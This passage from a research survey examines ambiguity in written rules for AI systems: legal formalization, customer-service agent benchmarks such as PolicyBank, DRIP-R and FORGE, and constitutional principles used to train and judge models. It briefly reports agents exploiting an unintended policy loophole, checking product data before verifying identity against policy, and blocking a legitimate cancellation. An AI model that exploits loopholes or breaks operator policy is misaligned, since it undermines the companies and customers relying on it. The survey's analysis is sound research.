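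Wang and Gilpin (2026), in *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic*, propose a further step for when the solver returns "neutral". Their system would compute the smallest set of extra axioms that would settle the matter, then ask a lawyer whether contract law or the context already establishes them. If the lawyer says no, the case is genuinely underspecified.

The hard part is choosing the axioms. The weakest assumption that gets from P to H is P → H itself, and asking a lawyer to confirm it is the same as asking whether the conclusion follows. A useful system would have to propose a more informative assumption, like the one about stated purposes, but the solver alone provides no basis for preferring it. Wang and Gilpin also suggest that a few simple axioms are a sign that a program can classify the example with confidence. But the assumption about stated purposes is very simple,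 and it decides whether the design firm may use the cost figures.

### Ambiguity collapse

A lawyer who answers such a question makes a decision that others can see and dispute. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) is about what happens when nobody asks. It defines *ambiguity collapse* as a model settling on one meaning for a term that has several legitimate interpretations, and so bypassing the people who would normally debate what the term means. The paper's use of "ambiguity" includes vagueness.

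In one example, an Iowa school district in 2023 had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts", and it used ChatGPT to screen its catalog instead of reviewing each book. A yes or no answer on whether the Bible depicts sex acts would hide that it is a borderline case. In another example, a federal judge, Kevin Newsom, consulted ChatGPT in an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". One answer was that it could be, though other prompts produced the opposite answer. A judge who chooses between these meanings has to give reasons that a higher court can review.

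People settle unclear terms all the time, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that models are different because one model's choices affect many users, people tend to treat its output as final, and there is usually no procedure for appeal. The paper is a conceptual argument illustrated with cases, so it doesn't establish how often these harms occur. A formal proof could make people even more likely to treat the output as final, and Wang and colleagues warn that users may assume formal outputs are infallible.

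Part of the argument also counts against formalization, because fixing the meaning of a deliberately open phrase can undo an agreement that depended on leaving it open. But an author can represent a contested term by a single undefined letter and specify only how the term connects to the rest of the rule.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose remedies at several stages:

- Developers could train models to recognize several readings, and sometimes reward them for asking a question or declining to decide.
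- Organizations could test each case against several paraphrases of a policy and send it to the policy's authors if the verdicts differ.
- Chat interfaces could show competing interpretations side by side, or let users switch between a best guess and the alternatives.
- When a request leaves details open, a system could show which ones it is about to fill in.

The last of these is the most relevant to silent assumptions. If the model adds the same premise every time, comparing paraphrases would miss it. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) treats agreement between two formalizations as evidence that they are faithful, so its method would miss the premise too.

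### When a missing premise is not a fault

Ordinary readers are often right to add premises. For example, people understand a contract to exclude illegal conduct even if no clause mentions it. Wang and Gilpin write that the changed labels "are not errors", because the original conclusions rested on assumptions that a lawyer could reasonably make. In their view, legal interpretation and formal logic are different ways of reasoning.

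A drafter could never write down every such assumption, and a partial list can do harm. If one clause explicitly requires the recipient to act lawfully, a court that applies the maxim Allen discussed (to mention one thing is to exclude the others) might question whether the remaining clauses require this too.

A missing premise is a problem when readers would fill it in differently or when it could easily turn out to be false. Almost everyone would take "regardless of the way or form" to include speech, so spelling that out would add little. The assumption about stated purposes is riskier, because companies that work together for years often find new reasons to share information. The drafter could describe the factory to a few people who will have to follow the agreement and ask whether the design firm may use the figures. If they disagree, the drafter needs to add a sentence to the clause.

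## Written policies for customer-service agents

Companies increasingly use language models as customer-service agents that can cancel a flight or refund an order themselves. The agent follows a policy written in prose, and when a rule is unclear, it has to choose an interpretation while the customer waits. Only the company can settle what its policy means, so asking the customer won't help.

τ-bench, released in 2024, is a popular test of such agents. Its successor, τ²-bench, came out in 2025. One language model plays the customer and another plays the agent, which has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. The 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks each have an expected outcome. The score depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the expected state (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026).

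*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites audits that found expected answers at odds with the written policy. The usual remedy is to correct these answers to match the policy. Choi and colleagues instead kept the answers, took them to be what the company really required, and treated the policy as faulty.

### Policy gaps

In PolicyBank's definition, a policy either permits or denies an action *a* in a state σ, which is a snapshot of the records and the conversation. Let π_spec be the written policy and π_req the one the company actually requires. The policy gap is the set of cases on which they differ:

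Gap = {(σ, *a*) : π_spec(σ, *a*) ≠ π_req(σ, *a*)}

Every pair in this set is a distinguishing situation for the two policies. An agent that breaks the written policy commits an *execution failure*. Choi and colleagues call it an *alignment failure* when an agent follows the written policy but breaks the required one.

The definition assigns the written policy exactly one verdict in each case, so it assumes that the text has only one reading. If the text has two readings, the same act can count as an execution failure or an alignment failure, depending on which reading the researchers used for π_spec.

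Choi and colleagues examined tasks that four models consistently failed, and found four gaps, which they sorted into three categories.

| Category | Written rule | What the expected answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scope: a list of examples looks complete | Travel insurance covers cancellation for health or weather reasons | The agent also cancels after a job loss or a work conflict |
| Under-specified exception | A customer can exchange an item for a different option of the same product | The agent replaces a broken chair with an identical one |
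| Under-specified exception | The agent can't change a flight's destination | The agent changes LaGuardia to JFK, since both serve New York |
| Logical contradiction: a condition that shouldn't be there | A customer who complains about a delay "and wants to change or cancel" can get $50 per passenger | The agent also compensates a customer who keeps the booking |

The delay rule is fairly clear, but according to Choi and colleagues, it isn't what the airline wanted. It doesn't conflict with another rule, so it isn't a contradiction in the sense used here. The exchange rule is also clear but lacks an exception. The insurance clause is the most plausible example of ambiguity of the four.

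The delay rule contains an ambiguity that Choi and colleagues don't list. Under the rule, the agent "can offer" a certificate. If "can" means "may", the agent has no duty to offer one, but in one task the expected answer includes a $50 certificate, even though the customer has instructions not to ask for compensation. The benchmark therefore scores "can" as if it were "must". Choi and colleagues' clarified version of the rule keeps "can offer" and adds that the agent "should check eligibility and offer compensation", so it contains both meanings.

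### Two readings of the insurance clause

According to the airline's policy, customers with travel insurance get all their money back if they have to cancel "given health or weather reasons". Take a customer who has insurance. Let C stand for "the insurance covers the cancellation", H for a health reason, W for a weather reason and R for any reason that the customer states. With ↔ for "if and only if", the readings are:

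- C ↔ (H ∨ W). The list is complete.
- C ↔ R. Health and weather are only examples.

The readings differ when the customer gives a reason unrelated to health or weather, such as losing a job. The sentence uses only "if", so its most literal translation is (H ∨ W) → C, which leaves open whether losing a job is covered. A reader who assumes that the insurance covers nothing else will treat the list as complete. Reading the list as examples is less natural, since the clause has no "such as" and an airline that accepted every reason would hardly need to mention two.

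Choi and colleagues aren't consistent about how far the coverage should extend. Their main text extends it to "legitimate unforeseen circumstances", while the clarification in their appendix accepts any reason the customer gives. With U for an unforeseen reason, that makes three candidates:

| Reason for canceling | C ↔ (H ∨ W) | C ↔ U | C ↔ R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | covered | covered | covered |
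| Loss of a job | not covered | covered | covered |
| A change of mind | not covered | not covered | covered |

In one of their test tasks, the agent is supposed to accept "change of plans" as a reason. That is a borderline case of "unforeseen", so the clarified rule would add vagueness that the original didn't have.

Palumbo and colleagues formalized the same airline policy by hand and chose the complete list. They also read the delay rule literally, so their version allows a certificate for a delay only after a change or cancellation, and only if the customer has asked for compensation. It would therefore block the answer that Choi and colleagues expect. Jihye Choi and Somesh Jha are authors on both papers.

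### Learning the rule from corrections

PolicyBank is a memory that an agent builds while a developer tests the agent. After each task, a second model reads the transcript and the developer's comments, then adds or revises a note about one use of a tool, such as canceling with insurance. The note records when it applies, what the agent must check and who is eligible. The agent can look up the note in later conversations.

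For each of the ten tasks affected by a gap, Choi and colleagues wrote three variants: a simpler one, one with a different customer or product, and a more complicated one. The table shows the share of these 30 variants that two models from late 2025 got right on a single attempt. ReasoningBank was the best of the earlier memory systems compared.

| Agent and domain | Policy text only | ReasoningBank | PolicyBank |
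|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, airline | 1% | 23% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, airline | 30% | 45% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, retail | 31% | 64% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, retail | 47% | 45% | 78% |

The paper's abstract describes the earlier systems' success on policy gaps as near zero. With one attempt, that is true only of some of these systems, and only when they use Gemini in the airline domain.

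Most of PolicyBank's improvement depends on what the developer tells it. In a further test with Gemini on the airline variants, Choi and colleagues changed the feedback:

| Feedback | Right on one attempt | Right on all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% |
| Pass or fail | 31% | 0% |
| Pass or fail, with an explanation | 74% | 48% |
| The researchers' clarified rule | 90% | 87% |

PolicyBank's headline figure, closing up to 82% of the gap to a human's clarification, is for single attempts, and it drops to about 55% when the agent must be correct four times in a row. The explanations also reveal much of the answer. For example, one is that the agent should offer compensation "regardless of modification intent", which is nearly the missing rule. With PolicyBank, the developer doesn't have to find and rewrite the faulty clause, but still has to know the right answer.

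A single correction can also make the system's notes too broad. After the developer corrected a refused cancellation, PolicyBank broadened its note on insurance. The agent then handled the variants correctly, but in a later task it approved a voluntary cancellation that the expected answer ruled out. Another correction led to a note that separated unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. Choi and colleagues describe this as reaching the true requirement, though the note doesn't match the clarification in their appendix.

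### Ambiguous cases from a real retailer

τ-bench's policies are inventions, and each task has one expected answer. Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026), in *DRIP-R*, used Amazon's published return policy and looked for requests that it leaves open. GPT-4.1 listed unclear clauses, and two experts checked each one against the policy. A smaller model then wrote 500 return requests that turned on these clauses.

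The researchers narrowed the requests down to 60 and had a model decide each one three times. They kept the 35 requests on which its decisions varied and added five on which they didn't, for a total of 40 tasks. Because the model had already given inconsistent decisions on most of these tasks, the benchmark probably shows more disagreement than ordinary return requests would.

DRIP-R uses "ambiguity" broadly. The requirement that goods be in "original or unused condition" is vague. The policy also forbids customers to combine items from different orders in one return but does not specify what happens if they do. Another clause requires tags, hygiene seals and the original packaging, but leaves unclear whether a missing tag rules out the return or only reduces the refund.

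Four models handled each task with ten simulated customers, who differed in personality and style. The seven possible outcomes included a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement, a refusal and a transfer to a human. All four models reached the same outcome in 4.2% of the 400 scenarios, and each reached a different outcome in 13.3%. In one task, the customer had bought a discounted three-pack of T-shirts, and one shirt had a problem. The policy doesn't make clear whether a customer can return part of a bundle, and pairs of models agreed on this task only 10% of the time.

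The models were also inconsistent from one run to the next. When Borkakoty and colleagues ran 98 scenarios three times, two runs of the same model agreed 69.5% of the time for GPT-4.1, 34.2% for GPT-5 and 28.6% for gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed with each other in 21.1% of cases, about the same as the roughly 20% expected from drawing outcomes at random in proportion to how often they occurred overall.

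Different readings of the policy don't explain all of this. Two agents may agree that the shirt is returnable, but one may offer a refund and the other a replacement. The simulated customers also behaved differently from run to run. But people also found the cases hard. When three annotators marked every outcome they considered plausible for ten of the tasks, they all chose the same set for only one task.

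DRIP-R's scores don't directly measure whether the agents noticed the ambiguity. The closest evidence is the 16% of conversations that ended with a transfer to a human, but agents can transfer customers for other reasons, and they can notice an ambiguity and decide anyway.

In a separate test on 80 scenarios, Borkakoty and colleagues added a definite rule for each unclear point. A model judge then scored the agents' adherence to the policy 0.26 points higher on a five-point scale. Reporting whether the agents now reached the same outcomes would have been more informative than comparing the quality of their conversations and decisions.

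### A policy translated into Datalog

A company can also fix the reading before the agent talks to anyone. Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE, a program that checks each action an agent attempts and blocks it if the company's formal policy forbids it. The policy is in Datalog, a language for rules that dates from research on databases. In each rule, the conclusion comes first and the conditions follow, with a comma for "and". Several rules with the same conclusion work like "or". Simplified, the hand-written rules on canceling a reservation *r* are:

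```
Allowed(r) :- BusinessCabin(r).
Allowed(r) :- AirlineCanceledFlight(r).
Allowed(r) :- BookedWithin24Hours(r).
Allowed(r) :- Insured(r), HealthOrWeather(r).
Deny(a)    :- Cancels(a, r), not Allowed(r).
```

In Datalog, "not Allowed(r)" holds whenever no rule proves that *r* is allowed, so these rules disallow cancellations by default. FORGE also resolves conflicts by always letting a denial override a permission. If the rules produce neither, the company's chosen default applies.

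Many companies will have their policy only in prose. FORGE can have a language model translate it, and Palumbo and colleagues describe several checks on the result:

1. *Clause tracing.* A model splits the policy into numbered requirements, each with a single condition for allowing, denying or changing an action. Every Datalog rule must name the requirement it came from. This exposes requirements without a rule and rules without a requirement.
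2. *Blind back-translation.* A model sees a rule but not the original text and puts the rule back into prose. A comparison with the original requirement can then show whether the meaning has changed.
3. *Agreement with a judge.* The system records an agent working without restrictions. For each action, a model judge reads the prose policy and the conversation, and decides whether the policy allows the action. The translation changes until its verdicts match the judge's, except where a review finds that the judge was wrong.

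A further check compares the translation's assumptions about message formats and data fields with the recorded conversations.

Clause tracing can miss an ambiguity because splitting a sentence into single conditions already requires an interpretation. A model that splits the bank's disclosure rule has to decide how the conditions are grouped before it can number them. Blind back-translation is better at catching rules the source can't support than at catching ambiguities, because if the source supports two readings, a rule expressing either one should pass.

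### Agreement between a translator and a judge

In their experiment, Palumbo and colleagues used the same underlying model as both translator and judge. They acknowledge that if both misread a condition in the same way, no disagreement will appear.

Suppose the model reads the insurance clause as a complete list 90% of the time, both when it translates and when it judges, and that the two readings are independent. The translator and the judge then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. This probability is the same whether or not the airline meant the list to be complete, so agreement is no evidence of what the airline meant. A disagreement would be more informative because it could alert the airline to the second reading.

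Checking a translation's decisions against the judge's can miss even a plain mistake. Palumbo and colleagues produced five translations of the airline policy using recordings from ten tasks, and all five matched the judge on every recorded decision. They then tested each translation on three other tasks, five times per task. Agents succeeded in 67% to 100% of the trials, depending on the translation, compared with 100% under the hand-written policy.

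Seven of the eight failures occurred on one task, where the translated rules blocked a legitimate cancellation. The main cause was the same kind of bracketing choice as in the bank's rule. Let B, A and N stand for the three routes to cancellation that don't involve insurance (business cabin, airline cancellation and a new booking), I for insurance and K for a reason that the insurance covers:

- Hand-written policy: B ∨ A ∨ N ∨ (I ∧ K)
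- Faulty translation: (B ∨ A ∨ N ∨ I) ∧ K

The faulty version requires a covered reason for every cancellation, so a business-class customer who changes her mind can't cancel, even though the policy lets her. The recordings contained only three attempted cancellations, and the judge considered all three violations, so a rule against all cancellations would have matched those judgments just as well.

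More recordings would have helped if at least one had contained a permissible cancellation without a covered reason. Given the faulty rule and a correct one from another of the five translations, a solver could have produced such a case, the business-class customer, without needing a recording of one.

### Disobedience or a defensible reading

When an agent refuses to let an insured customer cancel after he loses his job, its score depends on how the scorer reads the policy. Choi and colleagues would mark the refusal as a failure, but it is correct under Palumbo and colleagues' formal policy if no other route to cancellation applies.

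Ambiguity in a policy can affect how models compare. With only the policy text, Claude Opus 4.5 got 30% of the airline variants right and Gemini 3 Pro got 1%, which makes Claude look far more competent. But if the airline meant the clauses literally, Claude violated the policy in at least some of the variants it was marked as getting right, and Gemini was following the policy in some of those it was marked as getting wrong.

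Some answers are hard to classify even when the wording is clear. Borkakoty and colleagues mention an airline task that Claude Opus 4.5 solved through an unintended loophole in the policy. In another, the agent is expected to use a workaround, upgrading a reservation and then canceling it. Without knowing the purpose of the rules, it is hard to tell why one workaround would count as exploiting the policy and the other as good service.

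The scores also miss actual disobedience. Palumbo and colleagues checked 1,368 retail conversations run without FORGE for breaches of rules that the benchmark doesn't explicitly score. In 17 conversations, the agent looked up product information before verifying the customer's identity, which the policy forbids. Thirteen of these still received full marks because the database ended up in the right state.

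An agent that recognizes an unclear rule and transfers the customer to a human may not get credit either. The instructions for PolicyBank's reviewing model list "unnecessary escalation" as a failure, defined as transferring the customer or giving up when the agent could have helped. Whether the agent could have helped the man who lost his job depends on how one reads the insurance clause.

Clarifying the rules before scoring an agent makes it much easier to distinguish failures caused by unclear rules from failures to follow them. When Choi and colleagues gave Gemini their clarified rules, its success rate on the airline variants rose from 1% to 90%, while its success rate on the original airline tasks barely changed (from 66% to 68%). Nearly all of its failures on the variants were therefore due to differences between the written rules and the expected answers, not an inability to do the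 work. Failures that remain after the rules are clarified are much better evidence that an agent can't or won't follow the policy.

Someone with authority over the policy has to clarify it. Choi and colleagues assumed that the expected answers represented the developers' original intent, and inferred from them what the airline wanted. Since the airline is imaginary, only the benchmark's creators could confirm whether they had miswritten the policy or the answers.

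## Principles used to train and judge language models

Developers also use written rules before releasing a model. A person or a model judges an answer, a pair of answers or a whole conversation against a principle, and the verdict becomes a training or test label. If two judges interpret the principle differently, the same answer can get different labels.

Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses principles in two stages. In the first, a model answers potentially harmful requests, critiques each answer against a randomly chosen principle, and revises the answer. The developer then trains the model on the revised answers. In the second stage, a model picks whichever of two answers better follows a principle, and the developer uses these choices in further training.

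He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a model told to "minimize harm" might count only physical harm, or might also count emotional and reputational harm, and might switch between the two readings unpredictably. Suppose a user wants a newsletter item about a restaurant where three people fell ill. One answer names the restaurant, and the other only describes the symptoms. A judge that counts only physical harm would probably pick the first, because naming the restaurant lets readers avoid it, while one that also counts reputational harm might pick the second. If both judgments end up in the training data, the model is trained on contradictory readings of the same principle.

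### Disagreement as a measure

He and colleagues measure the ambiguity of a rule by how much reasonable interpreters disagree when they apply it. Each interpreter reads a conversation and answers yes or no to whether the response complies. If *p* is the share who answer yes, the disagreement is the entropy of the answers:

D = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

D is 0 when all interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five interpreters, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97. A rule's score is the average of D over many conversations.

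The study simulates the interpreters with two panels. One consists of five open-weight models from three developers. The other is a single model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which applies each rule under 12 instructions. The "narrow" instruction is to stay close to the text, and the "broad" one is to consider the rule's purpose. The other ten come from maxims that judges use, including the one Allen discussed, that mentioning one thing excludes the others.

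The rules were 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. For 20 of the rules, at least one of the five models disagreed with the rest on more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened on more than 85% of them. One of these two rules requires a response to "clearly recognize" a right to equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination.

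Some of this disagreement may come from how He and colleagues reworded the principles. Anthropic's versions are used to compare two answers and choose, for example, the one that *most* supports equality. The reworded versions are duties that every response must meet. If a user wants help with a spreadsheet, the original comparison is a tie, because neither answer mentions equality. Under the reworded rule, a judge has to decide whether a spreadsheet formula breaks the rule by not mentioning equality.

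The two panels also differed in which rules appeared ambiguous. None of the five rules that most divided the five models were among the five that most divided the single model under its 12 instructions. The equality rule was even among the single model's most stable. A rule can look clear when one model is given varied instructions, or sampled repeatedly, even though other models read it differently.

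### One principle before and after revision

To reduce disagreement, He and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite the rules. They rewarded it more when the 12 interpretations agreed on 20 difficult conversations, and added a smaller bonus for staying close to the original wording. The table shows the best revision of each of five rules, tested on 5,000 other conversations.

| Original: the response must … | Revision: the response must … | Disagreement before | After |
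|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
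| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The scores fell by between 72% and 95%. With 12 interpretations, the score is 0.41 when one interpretation differs from the other 11, and 1 when they split evenly. An average of 0.265 therefore means the interpretations differed on between 27% and 64% of the conversations. After the revision, they differed on between 3% and 7%.

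Writing the rule about torture as formulas shows what the revision changed. Let R stand for "the conversation concerns such treatment", D for "the response discourages it" and C for "the response promotes or condones it". The original has at least two readings, and a lenient reader might take it in a third way:

- D. Every response must discourage such treatment.
- R → D. A response must discourage it when the subject comes up.
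- ¬C. A response must not support it.

| Response | D | R → D | ¬C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bread recipe | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| A neutral account of the Roman slave trade | violated | violated | satisfied |
| An essay defending slavery | violated | violated | violated |

The revision adopts the last formula. The interpretations now agree because most conversations resemble the bread recipe. But the revision no longer requires the model to speak out against cruelty, even if the developer wanted it to.

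Seven people checked whether the revisions substantially changed the meaning, and most thought this one did not. The same group also approved a different revision of the same rule, under which a response must "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose" such treatment. The neutral account of the slave trade violates that version but satisfies the other. Of the six versions of the rewriting model, four produced a duty to condemn and two a ban on approval. Even He and colleagues reverse the change when they discuss it, describing the original as the ban and the revision as the duty. The original wording apparently allows both readings, and only the rule's author can decide which one applies.

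Low disagreement also doesn't show that a rule is good. A rule that every response violates would get a perfect score of 0. He and colleagues also tried prompting a model to revise rules without training it, and this method turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include a song or rhyme that promotes positive behavior. Judges can easily agree on whether a response contains a song. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a revised rule matches the rulemaker's intent, and they recommend human review.

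### Telling the judges how to read

The alternative is to leave the rule unchanged and give every judge the same instruction for interpreting it. He and his colleagues tried this with the five models on the five rules that had divided them most. For each rule, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no such instruction.

How much an instruction helped depended on the rule. Most of the 12 instructions reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", all but one created more disagreement in conversations where the models had previously agreed than they removed elsewhere.

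Giving every model the same instruction about how to interpret rules also means choosing one reading over others. Without such an instruction, all five models leaned toward broad interpretations on average. A developer who told them all to read narrowly might get more consistent labels, but many of the labels would change. Courts have to defend such choices in public, but an instruction in a judge model's prompt may never get outside review.

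### A detailed definition, repaired by patches

A developer can also write a much longer rule. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) replaced one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime with what they call constitutions. Both work for Cisco's AI security business, which needs content labeled in such categories for its products. The harassment constitution has more than 300 lines. Under it, harassment must involve a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behavior. It also includes exclusions, worked examples and rulings on edge cases.

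Each conversation gets two labels, one for intent and one for content. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the assistant refuses, the intent label is positive and the content label is negative. With a single label, each judge would have to decide whether a refused request counts as harassment.

Berlin and Swanda refine a constitution in four steps:

1. Models from different developers label the same conversations using the same document.
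2. When the models disagree, an AI agent traces the disagreement to a section of the document and drafts a patch, showing the text before and after.
3. A person accepts, changes or rejects the patch.
4. The models label the conversations again, to check that the patch resolved the disagreement without causing new ones.

They then compared the constitutions with the short definitions on WildChat. The table shows how many times per 1,000 conversations two models disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about intent.

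| Category | Gemini 3.1 Pro: paragraph | Gemini 3.1 Pro: constitution | GPT-5.4: paragraph | GPT-5.4: constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 11.5 | 0.7 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Nonviolent crime | 6.2 | 1.4 | 10.1 | 1.6 |
| Hate speech | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

Disagreement fell in all 30 comparisons, which covered five models, three categories and both labels. The largest reduction, the paper's headline figure, was 57-fold. It came from GPT-5.4 Mini on harassment intent, where disagreement fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000. The exact ratio is unreliable because the 0.4 has a margin of error of 0.3. The smallest reduction was about 1.5-fold.

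Part of the gain probably comes from narrower categories. Berlin and Swanda credit the constitutions' explicit exclusions, such as fiction without a real target and hostility toward an AI. The harassment constitution also tells judges to flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present. Few conversations meet that standard, and models that answer "no" to almost every conversation will rarely disagree. The revised rule about torture may have increased agreement similarly.

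The refinement also brought the labels closer to human judgment. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests used to test models, the first harassment constitution scored 0.47 against people's labels, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. After several rounds of patches, the score was 0.65, though the labels still missed 48% of the cases people had called harassment. The first version excluded political criticism of public figures, and 17 of the 26 cases it missed were requests to invent defamatory material about politicians. Models that all follow a clear but unwanted exclusion will agree with each other, so looking for disagreements between them may not reveal this kind of mistake.

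Under the constitutions, the three largest models still disagreed 191 times. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample by hand and found that most of the cases were ambiguous, with each model citing a different provision of the same document. For example, a rule about slurs could conflict with an exclusion for educational discussion. As with the bank's frozen account, two rules apply and nobody has ranked them. Other cases depended on how suspicious to be of the user. In one, the user asked how people smoke meth. Under the constitution, a similar question about pirating software counts as a request for information, but meth is more dangerous, and the text doesn't specify whether that matters.

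Some disagreement between labelers has little to do with the text of the rules. Four people labeled the HarmBench conversations using the same constitutions. In about 100 cases, such as a request to download a copyrighted film for free, three of the four did not flag a crime. The document lists piracy as a crime, so they apparently relied on their own idea of what counts as one. Three people disagreed on the intent label for nonviolent crime in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three models.

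Berlin and Swanda, who did not evaluate the patches systematically, report that most were on target but that a minority conflicted with earlier rulings or unrelated sections, and that some misled reviewers. Whoever approves a patch therefore has to compare it with the rest of a 300-line document, the kind of task Berlin and Swanda consider too demanding for human labelers.

### Disagreement about what a policy permits

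*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to policies in general. Its measure, DELTA, defines a policy's ambiguity as the disagreement among a chosen set of raters about how the policy applies to a chosen set of cases. Two policies' scores are therefore comparable only if the same kinds of raters applied both policies to the same cases.

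Each rater answers two questions about a case: does the policy permit it, and does the policy prohibit it? "Permits" counts as 1, "prohibits" as 0, and an answer of neither or both as ½. If *x̄* is the average over all raters, the disagreement for that case is 4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*), and the policy's score is the average over all cases. With ten raters:

| Answers | Average *x̄* | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
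| All ten: permitted | 1 | 0 |
| Nine permitted, one prohibited | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Five permitted, five prohibited | 0.5 | 1 |
| All ten: neither | 0.5 | 1 |

In the last row, the raters agree completely that the policy doesn't address the case, yet it gets the same score as an even split. DELTA's "ambiguity" thus includes gaps in the policy as well as competing readings and vague words. The formula can be split into two parts, one for raters who can't decide and one for differences between raters. An author should look at both, because the two problems need different fixes.

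Dong and colleagues also built an automated version. GPT-5 receives two policies on the same topic and tries to write cases that comply with one and violate the other. These cases resemble distinguishing situations, except that they separate two policies instead of two readings of one. GPT-5 also invents pairs of opposed raters, such as a university administrator and a student activist. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answers the questions as each of them.

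To test the simulated raters, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on free speech, ranging from a ban on physical violence to a commitment to truth. Thirty Americans, balanced between Democrats, Republicans and independents, applied each policy to 20 real campus controversies. The automated ranking of the policies by ambiguity had a correlation of 0.48 with the people's ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. When a model rated each policy's ambiguity directly, its ratings correlated only weakly with the people's scores, even when it was asked to imagine how people might disagree.

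So applying a policy to specific cases seems to work better than asking for an overall impression, although the correlation of 0.48 is moderate and comes from a single topic. The experiment also used real cases rather than GPT-5's, so it tested only the simulated raters.

In a second test, Dong and colleagues wrote ten policies that sounded vague but produced agreement, and ten that sounded precise but depended on a contested term. DELTA ranked the first ten as the least ambiguous, while direct ratings gave nearly the reverse order. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the test to expose the weakness of direct ratings. They also wrote the descriptions of the simulated raters so that the two groups would interpret the contested terms differently, so the result mainly shows that DELTA can detect a disagreement built into the test.

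With real raters, it can be hard to separate what a policy means from what they want it to mean. A Democrat and a Republican may disagree about whether a campus rule permits a speech because the rule is unclear, or because each hopes for a different result.

Dong and colleagues also used DELTA to test whether ambiguity helps people compromise, a reason some drafters give for leaving a point open. In four public consultations in Taiwan and Austria, statements with higher ambiguity scores did not win more support across opposing groups. In a British experiment on political discussion, people were less likely to agree strongly with more ambiguous statements but about as likely to oppose them. The ambiguity scores came from simulated raters, and legislators bargaining in private may behave differently from members of the public.

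### Testing a draft on a model

People writing rules can also look for problems while drafting. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor in which several people draft rules for a model together and see how the model responds. The researchers designed it after observing 19 workshops in which mental-health specialists wrote such rules with OpenAI but could not try them out on a model that followed their draft.

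In PolicyPad, each policy author has a private sidebar with sample conversations. The author can ask a model that follows the current draft for new answers, or continue a conversation. When the group saves a new version of the policy, the model answers all the sample conversations again. The authors can also edit one of its answers together, and PolicyPad then suggests a rule that would have produced the edited answer.

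Feng and colleagues tested the editor, PolicyPad, with 22 specialists in mental health or law, working in eight groups. Each group also used a simpler version without the sample conversations and other aids. With PolicyPad, the groups wrote 40 rules that were new compared with existing policies, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, or 51.9% of the rules they wrote. With the simpler version, they wrote 10 new rules, or 18.2%. Other specialists rated how important the policies were and how much they agreed with them, and neither rating differed significantly between the two versions.

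The study did not measure ambiguity. Both versions let authors test their draft on a model, so the difference in new rules reflects PolicyPad's other features more than testing. The specialists accepted every rule PolicyPad suggested and rarely challenged each other. A group working this way could easily approve a rule that its members understand differently.

One of the legal groups wrote that the model should answer "what can I do" questions and refer "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. A tenant might ask, "Can I stop paying rent until the heating works?" This is worded as the first kind of question, but the tenant probably wants advice on what to do. If the test model answers as the group expects, the group may never notice the ambiguity. Running the draft on models from several developers, as Berlin and Swanda do, would make the second reading more likely to appear.

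### Where each method looks

Formalizing a rule often hides its vague words, but disagreement over cases can reveal them. For example, judges who apply the bank's disclosure rule may well disagree about a caller who got two of three security questions right. This borderline case is hard to notice when the rule is written with the letter V.

If the caller is clearly verified but nobody has logged the request, the judges may disagree just as much, this time because the rule can be bracketed in two ways. The disagreement scores could be identical in the two cases, although the first calls for a definition of "verified" and the second for a decision about logging. The formulas V ∨ (S ∧ L) and (V ∨ S) ∧ L show exactly where the second problem lies. Asking the judges for their reasons, or having an agent trace the disagreement to a section, may also locate it, but a model's explanation can be wrong.

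The judges also need to see a case on which the readings differ. If one call in 1,000 has a verified caller and no log entry, a random sample of 200 calls has an 18% chance of including one. A solver can construct such a case directly, but it needs both readings written as formulas, whereas a judge from another developer might apply a reading that nobody has written down. Researchers have also used disagreements between models to stress-test published specifications.

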